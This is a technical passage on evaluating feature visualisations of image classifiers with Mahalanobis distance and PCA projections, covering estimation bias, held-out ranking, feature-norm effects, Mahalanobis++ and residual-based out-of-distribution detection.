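Suppose that a layer has 512 channels and a researcher estimates the mean and covariance matrix from 1,000 real images, without shrinkage. For p channels and n images, standard theory gives these averages:

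| Images scored | Average d² | With n = 1,000 and p = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Images used in the fit | p(n − 1)/n | about 512 |
| New real images | p(n² − 1)/(n(n − p − 2)) | about 1,053 |

The standard deviation of d² is only about 22 for the images used in the fit. Compared with those images, a visualisation with a d² of 1,053 would seem to lie 24 standard deviations above their average, although the average new photograph scores just as high.

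The bias has two causes. First, each image in the fit pulls the estimated mean towards itself and raises the estimated variance in its own direction, both of which lower its distance. Second, the fit underestimates the variance in some directions and overestimates it in others, which raises the distances of new images on average. If all 512 channels were independent with a true variance of 1, the variances estimated along the principal components would range from about 0.08 to 2.9. New images would still have a variance of 1 in the direction estimated at 0.08, so that direction alone would add about 12 to their d² on average, instead of 1. The overestimated variances would lower the distance by much less.

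More images reduce the bias, but slowly:

| Images used in the fit | Average d² for those images | Average d² for new real images |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 511 | 3,572 |
| 1,000 | 511 | 1,053 |
| 5,000 | 512 | 571 |
| 10,000 | 512 | 540 |
| 50,000 | 512 | 517 |

An image used in the fit can't score as high as the average new image. According to *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019), d² for a fitted point, multiplied by n/(n − 1)², exactly follows a Beta distribution, whose values never exceed 1. With 1,000 images in the fit, d² for a fitted image therefore can't exceed 998, however strange the image is.

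Textbook cut-offs have the same problem. If the true mean and covariance matrix were known, d² would follow a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal values. Rippel and colleagues use this distribution to set cut-offs. For 512 channels and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the cut-off is about 566. In the example with 1,000 images and no shrinkage, the d² of new photographs averages 1,053 with a standard deviation of about 95, so this cut-off would flag practically all of them.

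One correction is to include the new input when calculating the mean and covariance matrix, then rescale its distance and compare the result with a Beta distribution. *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) does this to classify text. The correction removes the bias if the data are Gaussian and the images outnumber the dimensions. But shrinkage changes the distribution, and real activations are not exactly Gaussian.

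Held-out images avoid both difficulties, because the same errors in μ and Σ affect their scores and the visualisation's score. If there are too few images to set some aside, the researcher can divide them into five parts, score each part using a fit to the other four, and score the visualisation with all five fits. The false-alarm rate of the resulting rank is only approximate.

### How much more data can help

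Maciejewski and colleagues demonstrated the bias in a simulation with 2,000 independent Gaussian variables, about as many as the channels in ResNet-101's last layer. They estimated that an unfamiliar point needed a Mahalanobis distance above about 62 to stand out from new points from the fitted distribution when the fit used 5,000 points, and above about 50 when it used 20,000. The minimum covariance determinant, an estimator designed to resist outliers, widened the gap between fitted and new points.

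They then shifted the mean of the unfamiliar data by 8 standard deviations. They used a t-statistic to measure how well the distance separated these data from new familiar points, and it rose from 39 with 5,000 training points to 154 with 50,000. But they generated as many test points as training points, and a t-statistic grows with the number of test points even if the separation stays the same. In standard deviations, the separation rose only from about 0.8 to 1.0.

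Even a perfect covariance matrix would do little better. The shift adds 64 to the average d², but d² has a standard deviation of about 63 across familiar points because it sums random variation over 2,000 dimensions. A visualisation can therefore have a clear abnormality in one channel and an ordinary total distance, which is another reason to examine the channels individually.

The test was far more sensitive to missing correlations. In another simulation, 1,000 of the variables in the familiar data had correlations of 0.5, while the unfamiliar data had none. With 20,000 training points and the same shift of 8, the t-statistic rose from 95 to 1,278, or from about 1 to 13 standard deviations. For the same reason, a visualisation should be easier to detect if it activates one channel without the others that normally activate with it.

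On real activations, the gap between fitted and new images had a second source. Maciejewski and colleagues compared the distances of training and test images for the network trained on CIFAR-10. The average t-statistic was 40.1 with a covariance matrix per class, 8.8 with a shared one, and 8.9 with Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance matrix. The remaining gap probably arises because the network has learned from the training images. Holding out part of the training set corrects for errors in the covariance estimate but not for this effect. Scoring some validation images as well would show how large the effect is.

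### A test on optimised time series

The study that comes closest to testing feature visualisations is by Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*. They trained a ResNet to classify recordings from car engines into two classes, then used activation maximisation to generate a recording for each class. They measured its Mahalanobis distance from the training recordings, using activations that appear to be the network's two class outputs:

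| Input | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training recordings, lowest to highest | 0.11 to 5.18 | 0.10 to 4.61 |
| Earlier method based on frequencies | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Activation raised without penalties | 13.86 | 137.74 |
| Activation steered to a target, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.54 |
| Their method, aimed at the class centre | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Their method, aimed at high activation | 8.41 | 3.53 |

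The recordings made without penalties had clearly abnormal Mahalanobis distances. The version aimed at high activation also fell outside the training range for class 0. Schlegel and colleagues regard this as intended, because that version was meant to produce borderline cases.

The range from lowest to highest is a generous baseline because a single unusual recording can set the upper limit. The score of 3.92 is within the range, but if the two outputs followed a Gaussian distribution, only about 1 recording in 2,200 would score higher. Ranking the score among those of held-out recordings would have shown how unusual it is. With only two outputs and 3,601 training recordings, the bias from scoring the same recordings used to fit the distribution would have been negligible, but a test on two outputs also covers very little of what happens inside the network.

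Schlegel and colleagues also calculated the distance from the raw values of the recordings, at 500 points in time. The class 0 recording aimed at the centre, which scored 1.63 on activations, had a distance of about 124 million on the raw values, while no training recording of that class exceeded 56. They had expected raw data to work poorly for the test. Neighbouring values in such recordings are probably so highly correlated that some directions have almost no variance, and dividing by a variance close to zero can make a small deviation produce a very large distance. Scoring held-out recordings would help to show how much of the 124 million comes from this instability, because it would raise their distances too.

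## When a Mahalanobis distance misleads

A low Mahalanobis distance normally counts as evidence that a visualisation resembles real data, but in a layer with many channels, a visualisation can have a lower distance than almost any real image.

### Distances that are too small

Suppose a layer has 512 channels, the activations of real images follow a Gaussian distribution, and we know its mean and covariance matrix exactly. The squared Mahalanobis distance d² of a real image is then a sum of 512 squared standard normal values. Each has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so d² has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32. Real images therefore lie at a distance of about √512 ≈ 22.6 from the mean, and 95% of them lie between about 21.2 and 24.0. A visualisation at a distance of 15 is closer to the mean than practically any real image, because its d² of 225 is about 9 standard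 deviations below the average.

This seems odd, because the mean is the most probable single point. But there is very little room near it. The share of images at a distance r is proportional to

r⁵¹¹ × e^(−r²/2)

The first factor measures the volume available at that distance, and the second measures how densely images fill it. Moving from a distance of 15 to 22.6 reduces the density by a factor of about 10⁶² but increases the volume by a factor of about 10⁹¹. Real images therefore form a thin shell around the mean, just as nearly all samples of 1,000 independent numbers lie far from the all-zeros point.

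A visualisation can fall inside the shell if it shows only what a class has in common and leaves out the individual details that push each photograph away from the mean. Tagade and Rumbelow's prototypes may be an example, although they measured closeness to the class mean by L1 distance rather than Mahalanobis distance. Such an image can still be a good summary of the class, but it isn't a typical member.

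The test therefore needs two sides. Let k_far be the number of held-out real images at least as far out as the visualisation, and k_near the number at least as close to the mean. With n held-out images,

two-sided rank = 2 × (1 + the smaller of k_far and k_near) / (n + 1)

With 200 held-out images, the lowest possible rank is 2/201, or about 0.01, twice the floor of the one-sided test.

The normal range should again come from held-out images. If the covariance matrix were estimated from only 1,000 images, new photographs would lie at a distance of about 32 from the mean, so even a distance of 22.6 would be suspiciously small.

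A two-sided test can still miss an image that deviates too much along one principal component and too little along the others. The squared distance, d², is the sum of the squared deviations along each component, each divided by that component's variance. Each term averages 1 for real images. Suppose a visualisation is 15 standard deviations out along one component, which adds 225, while its other 511 terms average only 0.56 because it lacks ordinary detail. Its d² is then about 511, close to the average of 512. Ranking the largest term and the sum of the others separately against those of real images would reveal both problems.

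### How activations depart from a Gaussian

Mahalanobis distance with one mean per class and a shared covariance matrix models every class as a Gaussian of the same shape. Ranking against held-out images keeps the false-alarm rate roughly correct even when the classes don't fit this model. But a very strange image may then get a smaller distance than an ordinary one.

A Mahalanobis distance can be misleadingly small after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a channel's values follow a standard normal distribution before the ReLU, then afterwards half of them are zero, the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.58. Zero is therefore only 0.683 standard deviations below the mean. In a layer with 512 independent channels like this, an image that activates none of them has a d² of 512 × 0.683², or about 239. Its distance is about 15.5, while real images lie about 22.6 from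 the mean. A one-sided test would therefore rate this image as more typical than almost any photograph. Averaging over positions makes exact zeros less common, but activations still can't fall below zero.

A single class can contain several clusters, just as one channel can respond to both burritos and dogs. For example, a dog class might include close-ups of the face and photographs of the whole animal. A visualisation halfway between these clusters can have a very small Mahalanobis distance even if it resembles neither, and using a separate mean for each class doesn't prevent this.

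Activations can also depart from a Gaussian distribution by having heavy tails, which means that extreme values are more common. This often happens because some images produce stronger activations than others throughout the layer. Suppose half the photographs deviate from the mean half as strongly as the Gaussian model predicts, and the other half 1.32 times as strongly. The average d² is still 512, but the distances cluster around 11.3 and 29.9, and no photograph lies at 22.6, the typical distance under the Gaussian model. A visualisation at 15 would fall in the gap between the clusters, and even a two-sided rank would not show that it is unusual.

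Müller and Hein found heavy-tailed activations in several ImageNet classifiers. They subtracted the class mean from each training image's activations in the second-to-last layer and compared the results with a normal distribution along several directions. In the vision transformers SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, extreme values were much more common than under a normal distribution. Activations in a transformer trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation, were close to normally distributed.

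The classes also varied by different amounts. Müller and Hein set a cut-off for SwinV2-B that accepted 95% of ImageNet's validation images, and the rejected 5% came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. If every image were equally likely to be rejected, we would expect the rejected images to come from about 920 classes. A visualisation of a class that varies a lot could therefore look abnormal compared with held-out images of all classes, but ordinary compared with images of its own class.

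### Feature norms and Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis distance works better in some networks than in others, and Müller and Hein trace much of this variation to the feature norm, the length of an image's activation vector. They tested the distance on NINCO, a set of images of objects outside ImageNet's classes. In the augreg transformer, a cut-off that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 31.3% of NINCO images. In SwinV2-B, it accepted 58.2%, although SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier.

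If a class's activations are Gaussian, their norms should barely vary in a layer with many channels. Müller and Hein prove that the squared norm stays close to

tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖²

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the channels' variances and ‖μ‖ is the length of the class mean. They then drew simulated activations from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B. The simulated norms varied little, as predicted, but the real norms varied greatly both within and between classes.

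In SwinV2-B, images whose activation vectors had small norms got small distances whether or not they were familiar. Researchers tested this by multiplying the activation vectors of NINCO images by a constant and leaving the ImageNet vectors unchanged. The distance detected every NINCO image as unfamiliar when the vectors were doubled and none when they were halved. Vectors of all zeros also passed as familiar.

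This helps explain why Mahalanobis distance often fails on black, plain-coloured or noise images, which tend to have small norms. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of synthetic image and counted the distance as failing on a kind if it missed at least 10% of those images. It failed on 10 kinds with SwinV2, 14 with a CLIP vision transformer and 5 with ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every activation vector z by its length before computing the means, covariance matrix and distances:

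ẑ = z / ‖z‖

All vectors then have a length of 1 and differ only in direction. The share of unfamiliar images that the distance missed changed as follows:

| Networks | Unfamiliar images | Missed without normalisation | Missed with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 ImageNet networks | Five datasets | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| 44 ImageNet networks | NINCO only | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| SwinV2-B | Five datasets | 41.6% | 26.7% |
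| ResNet50 | Five datasets | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Eight CIFAR-100 networks | Six datasets | 52.5% | 44.1% |

The five datasets were NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, OpenImages-O and Texture. Normalisation improved the average in 41 of the 44 ImageNet networks. It also eliminated all the failures on synthetic images in SwinV2, the CLIP transformer and ConvNeXtV2.

The ResNet50 exception matters because many studies of feature visualisation use similar convolutional networks. Normalisation reduced its miss rate on NINCO and SSB-hard, the datasets most like ImageNet, from 75.5% to 65.4%, but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on the other three datasets. The other two exceptions were augreg transformers, whose norms were already well behaved.

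### What normalisation hides in a visualisation

Normalisation should not be the only test of a visualisation whose main abnormality is a large norm, because it removes the norm. In the toy layer with channels for fur and eyes, suppose a visualisation produces activations of (50, 50). The photographs have a mean of (5, 5) and a variance of 9 along the diagonal, so the visualisation is about 21 standard deviations from the mean. Dividing its activations by their length gives (0.71, 0.71). The photographs at (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8) normalise to the same point, so the visualisation now looks ordinary.

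The visualisation at (8, 2) becomes (0.97, 0.24), which is still far from all five photographs. So normalisation preserves an odd combination of channels but removes an exaggerated response. This matters because activation maximisation often produces exaggerated responses, such as the tenfold activations that Borowski and colleagues measured.

It makes sense to report the norm and the normalised distance as separate tests, each with its own two-sided rank. A visualisation with a huge norm but an ordinary normalised distance activates a familiar combination of channels too strongly, whereas a large normalised distance with an ordinary norm indicates an unfamiliar combination. The separate tests would also catch a low-contrast image whose small norm may make its unnormalised distance look ordinary. With two tests, the cut-off for each rank should be half what it would be for one.

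### Which networks suit the distance

How much normalisation helps depends on the network. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, use an adjustable version:

z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β to 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, a norm ten times the usual size shrinks to about 3.2 times the usual size. A negative β makes an unusual norm more extreme. The best value varied widely between networks and datasets, and was sometimes negative.

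Janiak and colleagues also identified two properties of the familiar images' activations that predict how well the distance works. The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions in which activations vary around a typical image. If points lie on a flat sheet, doubling the radius around one of them encloses about four times as many neighbours (2²), and if they fill a solid, about eight times as many (2³). They estimate the dimensionality from this growth rate, using the distances to an image's 50 nearest neighbours.

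The second property is how quickly the variance within classes falls from one principal component to the next. The researchers plot the natural logarithm of the variance for each component in order and fit a straight line. If the line falls by 0.01 per component in a layer with 768 channels, the smallest variance is about 1/2,100 of the largest. A deviation along the last component then adds about 2,100 times as much to d² as an equal deviation along the first.

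Across the pretrained vision models in the study, detection was generally better when the product of the dimensionality and the steepness of the line was lower. Neither property was enough on its own. The main comparison of detectors covers 12 transformer-based ImageNet classifiers and Müller and Hein's five unfamiliar datasets. On average, the distance missed 37.2% of unfamiliar images without normalisation, 36.0% with β = 1, and 35.3% when the researchers used the product to choose β for each network. The gain is small but useful, because choosing β this way requires no unfamiliar images.

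Janiak and colleagues choose β by computing the product for a range of values and taking the clearest turning point. This is usually a maximum, even though a lower product predicts better detection across networks. They acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not determine the best β for a single network.

To explain these results, they split the squared distance into two factors:

d² = (squared length of the deviation from the mean) × (stretch)

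The stretch is large when the deviation is in directions where real images vary little. In the toy layer, photograph 5 and the visualisation at (8, 2) both have a squared deviation of 18, but the stretch is 1/9 for the photograph and 1 for the visualisation, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 18. Reporting both the squared deviation and the stretch for a real visualisation would show whether it is far from the mean or deviates from it in an unusual direction.

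Janiak and colleagues argue that the distance becomes less stable when these factors vary a lot among familiar images. They fitted a formula to predict this instability as β changed, using the dimensionality, the steepness and the curvature of the variance plot. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual instability was about 0.54, with an interquartile range of 0.67, so the formula worked well for some networks and poorly for others.

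The two properties are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for judging a single score. There is no established value of the product below which the distance is safe to use, and all the unfamiliar inputs in the study were natural images. A more direct check is to compute the distance in the layer under study for black images, noise and photographs from other datasets, and see whether their scores are abnormal.

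### Disagreement with perceived realism

A visualisation can also have a small Mahalanobis distance and still look wrong to a person. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) compared Mahalanobis distance with a jury of three vision-language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They took 40 photographs from a car-mounted camera on clear days and edited them to show fog, rain, snow or night, using two rule-based programs and four generative models.

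Each judge saw the original and the edited image and accepted the edit only if the weather or darkness looked realistic and the scene was otherwise the same. Six methods, four conditions and 40 photographs would give 960 images, but the analysis of disagreements covers 1,025. All three judges accepted 410 of these, all three rejected 187, and they disagreed on the other 428.

For the distance, Ruck and colleagues used activation vectors from CLIP and DINOv3, two general-purpose image networks. They calculated a relative Mahalanobis distance:

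d_rel = d_condition − d_background

The first term is the distance from real photographs of the intended condition, and the second is the distance from real photographs of all four conditions together. Held-out real photographs averaged close to zero.

The researchers then inspected the strongest disagreements: accepted images with the largest distances and rejected images with the smallest. The most striking were among the night images. Some rejected images were almost completely black and scored between 92 and 142. Accepted images with visible streets, headlights and street lamps scored between 337 and 406, so by this measure they were much less realistic. One rejected "rain" image scored −2.4, lower than the average real rain photograph, although it had a blue tint and no visible rain or wet surfaces. Ruck and colleagues concluded that the jury was the better guide to perceived realism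 when the two measures disagreed.

That seems right for the examples they describe, but the evidence is limited. They chose the most extreme disagreements, so the examples don't show how often the distance is wrong. They also relied on their own inspection, without independent human raters. The jury is not a very consistent standard either, since Gemini accepted 44% of the edited images, GPT-4o 72% and Claude 76%.

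Some of the failures may come from how the distance was calculated. The researchers suggest that black images score well because darkness resembles night in these networks. But a black image may instead be far from every kind of photograph, so that subtracting the background distance removes much of its distance from the night photographs. If it were 500 from the night photographs and 400 from the background, its relative distance would be only 100. A convincing night image with distances of 450 and 100 would get a worse score of 350, even though it is closer to real night photographs. Reporting d_condition separately would show which explanation is correct. Errors in estimating the covariance may also have contributed, because the vectors had 768 or 1,024 dimensions and each condition had, on average, fewer than 900 reference photographs.

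The study also used edited photographs, which keep most of a real scene, so its results may not apply to feature visualisations that start from noise. More importantly, perceived realism and normal activations are different properties, as the model metamers of Feather and colleagues show. Human judgements of realism therefore can't replace measured activations as evidence of what the network computes, and a Mahalanobis distance can't establish that people would recognise a dog in the picture.

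### Finding the cause

A histogram of the held-out images' squared distances is the best place to start. For 512 Gaussian channels, the standard deviation should be about 6% of the mean (32/512). A much wider histogram suggests heavy tails or norms that vary between images. Two peaks suggest separate groups, and colouring the bars by class shows whether the groups are classes. If the histogram is narrow but far to the right of 512, the likely cause is error in the covariance matrix. Marking the visualisation's squared distance on the same plot shows whether it falls to the left of the photographs or in a gap between peaks.

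Next, the researcher can plot each held-out image's norm against its distance. If the points rise together, as they did in SwinV2-B, the distance partly measures the strength of the response, so the normalised distance is needed too. Müller and Hein's scaling experiment is also easy to repeat on a visualisation by multiplying its activation vector by 0.5 and by 2 and recalculating both distances. The normalised distance won't change. If halving the vector turns an abnormal unnormalised score into a normal one, the original result depended heavily on response strength.

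Clusters within a class are harder to see in a plot of distances, because the distance discards direction. The remedy is to cluster the reference images first, as with channels that respond to several things.

Measuring the distance at a second layer can show whether the result depends on one unusual set of activations. If a visualisation is abnormal only in a layer where the distance also fails on black images and noise, that layer provides little evidence. The result is more convincing if it holds in several layers with sensible baselines. The layers are not independent, though, because each computes its activations from earlier ones.

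A distance that works well in one network may work badly in another, even if the two share an architecture. Müller and Hein compared several ViT-B16 transformers that had been trained differently, and the average share of unfamiliar images missed ranged from 25.7% to 54.2%. If a visualisation is abnormal in the network it was optimised for but normal in a second network, the optimisation may have exploited quirks of the first. The abnormal score still matters, because the visualisation is supposed to explain the first network.

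## Drawing PCA projections and measuring what they leave out

A Mahalanobis distance reduces a layer's activations to one number, so it can't show in which directions a visualisation is unusual. A PCA projection can show some of these directions by placing each image on a two-dimensional plot, where a reader can see whether the visualisations fall among the photographs. But the layer may have hundreds of dimensions, and a visualisation that looks ordinary in the two plotted can be very unusual in the others.

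### Fitting the components on real images

The researcher starts by computing the mean μ of the reference images' activation vectors and subtracting it from every vector. PCA then gives the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on, each scaled to length 1, and the variance λᵢ of the reference images along each one. For an input with activation vector x, the coordinate on component i is

zᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − μ)

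The first two coordinates give the input's position on the usual plot.

Held-out photographs and visualisations must be projected using the same mean and the same components. Centring the visualisations on their own mean would move them to the middle of the plot, wherever they lie. Research on unfamiliar inputs follows the same rule. *SubspaceAD* (2026), a method for finding anomalies in images, fits its components on normal images only. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) fits them on familiar data and projects the unfamiliar data onto the same directions.

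The plot should include the usual baselines, each with its own marker. Each axis label should give the explained variance, which is λᵢ divided by the sum of all the variances.

The choice of reference images determines what the axes mean. Components fitted to photographs of many classes mostly describe differences between classes, so they help show which class a visualisation falls near. Components fitted to deviations from each class's mean describe variation within classes, which is more useful for judging whether a visualisation is a normal member of its class.

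One pair of components is rarely enough, but a layer with 512 channels has 130,816 possible pairs, so a sensible report plots the first few (components 1 and 2, then 3 and 4) and adds a chart of zᵢ²/λᵢ for every component. If it also plots the component on which the visualisation is most extreme, the fair baseline is each held-out photograph's own most extreme component, as with a search across layers. A photograph typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean on that component if the 512 components are independent and Gaussian.

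### Why the fit should leave the visualisations out

If the researcher fits PCA on photographs and visualisations together, the difference between the two groups becomes part of the variance that PCA tries to capture. Suppose that a fraction f of the images are visualisations, and that their mean lies at a distance D from the photographs' mean. The difference then adds

f(1 − f)D²

to the variance along the line between the two means.

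Whether a PCA plot shows a gap between visualisations and photographs can depend on how many visualisations the researcher made. Suppose the photographs have variances of 100, 25 and 0.04 along three components of a layer's activations, and the visualisations lie 30 units away along the third. With equal numbers of each, the difference adds 0.25 × 900 = 225 to the variance along the third component, which becomes the first axis of the plot and separates the two groups. With 10 visualisations and 1,000 photographs, the difference adds only about 9, so the component stays in third place and a two-component plot does not show the gap.

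Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show a similar effect in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. When they added outliers to data with two clusters and fitted PCA to all of it, the outliers dominated the structure of the plot.

A joint fit can still quickly reveal a large difference between the photographs and the visualisations. But an axis that follows this difference no longer describes how photographs vary, so distance along it is a poor measure of how unusual the visualisations are.

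### Splitting the Mahalanobis distance by component

The coordinates in a PCA plot are also the ingredients of the Mahalanobis distance. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the components, and Λ the diagonal matrix of their variances. The covariance matrix is then

Σ = UΛUᵀ

Because the columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles, the inverse is UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ. Substituting this into the formula for the squared distance, and writing z for Uᵀ(x − μ), gives

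d² = zᵀΛ⁻¹z = z₁²/λ₁ + z₂²/λ₂ + … + zₚ²/λₚ

where p is the number of channels. For a plot of the first two components, the first two terms are the part of d² that the plot shows, and the remaining terms are the part it drops.

With exact variances, each principal component contributes an average of 1 to d² for real images. In a layer with 512 channels, d² therefore averages 512, and a plot of two components captures 2 of that, or about 0.4%. This holds even if the two components explain 99% of the variance, because explained variance measures spread in ordinary straight-line distance.

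The components must come from the same covariance matrix as the distance, so after shrinkage each λᵢ must be the shrunken variance.

The layer with variances of 100, 25 and 0.04 shows how misleading a plot can be. Its first two components explain 125/125.04, or 99.97%, of the variance. Here are three inputs, with their coordinates on the three components:

| Input | Straight-line distance | d² shown | d² dropped | Mahalanobis distance |
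|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical photograph (10, 5, 0.2) | 11.2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Visualisation A (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Visualisation B (30, 0, 0) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

Visualisation A sits at the exact centre of the plot and is much closer to the mean in straight-line distance than the photograph is. But it lies 10 standard deviations from the mean along the third component, a direction in which real images hardly vary.

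Visualisation B is only 3 standard deviations from the mean, but it looks like an outlier because it lies along the direction in which photographs vary most, which puts it at the edge of the plot. If that direction corresponds to the amount of fur in the picture, B is just a very furry image. A point at (100, 0, 0) would be an outlier, since no ordinary photograph is 10 standard deviations from the mean. Dividing each coordinate by √λᵢ before plotting makes such differences easier to judge, but it does not reveal A.

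### The residual

The simplest companion to the plot is the residual norm, the length of whatever the plotted components leave out. For a plot of two components, it is

‖r‖ = √(‖x − μ‖² − z₁² − z₂²)

which equals the square root of z₃² + … + zₚ². It is 0.2 for the photograph, 2 for visualisation A and 0 for visualisation B.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that a small residual means the components retain the input's main patterns, and a large one means the input varies significantly in other directions. Whether a residual counts as small depends on the residuals of real images. A's squared residual is 4, which is 100 times the average of 0.04 for real images in this layer, even though its unsquared residual of 2 looks negligible beside the photograph's straight-line distance of 11.2.

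The comparison needs held-out photographs, because PCA fits the reference images too closely. If the researcher kept all 49 components that 50 reference images allow, each of those images would have a residual of zero, while any new photograph would almost certainly have one above zero. Keeping fewer components reduces this bias but does not remove it.

The residual norm also weights all the dropped directions equally. Suppose a plot drops two components with variances of 4 and 0.04. A deviation of 2 is one standard deviation along the first and ten along the second, but the residual norm is 2 in both cases. The dropped part of d² differs between the two cases because it divides each squared coordinate by its variance. In the probabilistic version of PCA that *SubspaceAD* uses, all the dropped directions have the same variance, so the two measures rank images identically.

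Real residuals can be far from this ideal. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) studied medical images using an autoencoder, which compresses activation vectors and then reconstructs them. More than 90% of the variance in the reconstruction errors lay in fewer than a third of their principal components. Relative to familiar images, the deviations of unfamiliar images were on average 1.64 times as large in the low-variance components as in the high-variance ones.

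Scoring the errors by Mahalanobis distance instead of their plain length raised the average AUROC over five tests from 81.6% to 86.0%. However, the plain residual from ordinary PCA already reached 85.0%. Dividing by the variances is therefore better justified for the autoencoder than for PCA, at least on these images.

A third option is the angle between an input's deviation from the mean and the plotted plane. Its cosine is √(z₁² + z₂²)/‖x − μ‖. *GradPCA* (2025) uses a similar score, but on gradients instead of activations. It cites earlier work by Guan and colleagues, who found that the angle is often better than residual size for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

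The angle measures direction regardless of strength. A photograph at (10, 0, 0.2) and an input ten times as far out in the same direction, at (100, 0, 2), have the same angle, although the second has ten times the residual. Visualisation A has the same residual as the second input but lies at right angles to the plane. Like dividing activations by their norm, using the angle hides exaggerated responses, so it is best to report the residual norm as well. The angle is also unreliable for inputs very close to the mean, where a tiny deviation can point in any direction.

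### Which components reveal unfamiliar inputs

The example with three components gives the smallest one all the important information. Whether real networks behave this way is an empirical question, and *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* offers the clearest test. Its authors, Kamoi and Kobayashi, took the second-to-last layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, subtracted the class means and fitted PCA. The first 9 of the 512 components explained almost all the variance. They then calculated the distance from different groups of components and tried to tell CIFAR-10 images from the house numbers in SVHN:

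| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all 512 components | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis distance, components 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Mahalanobis distance, components 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Euclidean distance | 89.33% |

Leaving out the nine components with nearly all the variance made no real difference, and using only those nine made detection worse.

The paper also reports detection rates at a fixed cut-off, which are inconsistent with these results. For components 1 to 9, it reports rejecting 93.7% of SVHN images while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images. These rates imply an AUROC of at least 89.0%, but the table lists 88.09%. At least one of the detection rates or the AUROC must be wrong, so small differences between the scores deserve little weight.

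In a second experiment, Kamoi and Kobayashi trained simple classifiers on the components. Using only the first nine gave an accuracy of 94.05%, almost the same as using all 512 (94.11%). Using components 10 to 512 gave only 20.48%, where chance is 10%. So the directions most useful for recognising CIFAR-10 classes were largely separate from those most useful for detecting SVHN images.

This is a problem for plots of class visualisations, because raising the class logit probably moves the image mainly along the components that matter for classification. A plot of the first two components may then mostly show that the optimisation worked. The inference has not been tested on feature visualisations, but it is a good reason to examine the late components too.

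*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) connects the pattern to neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's activations tend to cluster tightly around the class means, so nearly all the variance lies in the few directions that separate classes. Differences along these directions can then mask unusual values in the other directions. Peng and colleagues measure an image's distance from familiar images separately in the main components and in the residual, put both distances on a common scale and combine them.

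For a network trained on CIFAR-100, this reduced the share of MNIST handwritten digits that the method missed from 31.3% to 2.3%, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images. The benefit was much smaller for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the average share of unfamiliar images missed fell from 57.1% to 54.6%. The share missed rose on two of the seven unfamiliar datasets, from 64.9% to 74.5% for ImageNet-O and from 11.9% to 15.9% for Textures, so using the residual doesn't help with every kind of image.

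Not all networks keep the useful signal in low-variance directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested metric-learning networks, which learn to place examples of the same class close together. With handwritten characters from Omniglot as the familiar data and EMNIST as the unfamiliar data, Euclidean distance beat Mahalanobis distance by 84.7% to 80.3% AUROC in one such network and by 72.4% to 57.5% in another. In an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, Mahalanobis distance won by 80.7% to 47.5%.

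### A signal that came from blank borders

A large deviation along a late component can also have a trivial cause. Hendrycks and Gimpel's *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) applied PCA to pixel values and rescaled every component to the same variance. Along the late components, the spread of values differed between adversarial and ordinary images. On MNIST, this spread from the 700th component onwards separated the two perfectly.

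Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced the MNIST result with a stronger attack and traced it to the border pixels. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so these pixels are nearly always zero. The last 74 of the 784 components consisted mainly of border pixels and accounted for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. The attack had made some of these pixels slightly brighter than zero, which was enough to produce a huge deviation. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference.

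In a layer of activations, nearly silent channels can have the same effect as these border pixels. If one late component contributes most of a visualisation's d², the researcher should check whether such channels have large weights in it. If they do, the result supports a narrower claim than saying the visualisation's activations are unusual in general.

A PCA-based detector may also work for one method of generating images and fail for another. Carlini and Wagner re-tested a detector by Li and colleagues that applies PCA to activations inside the network. Its first stage originally caught 80% of adversarial ImageNet images with no false alarms. With Carlini and Wagner's own attack on CIFAR-10, the first stage caught 56% and wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary images. The two tests used different datasets and attacks, so we can't tell which caused the worse result, but it would be unwise to assume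 that results for one feature visualisation method apply to another.

### Activation atlases and other non-linear maps

Many published maps of activations use t-SNE or UMAP instead of PCA. t-SNE turns the distances from each point into probabilities that are highest for its nearest neighbours. It then moves the points around a flat map until the neighbour probabilities on the map match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP is also designed to preserve local neighbourhoods. The axes of these maps have no meaning of their own, and there is no simple equivalent of the PCA residual.

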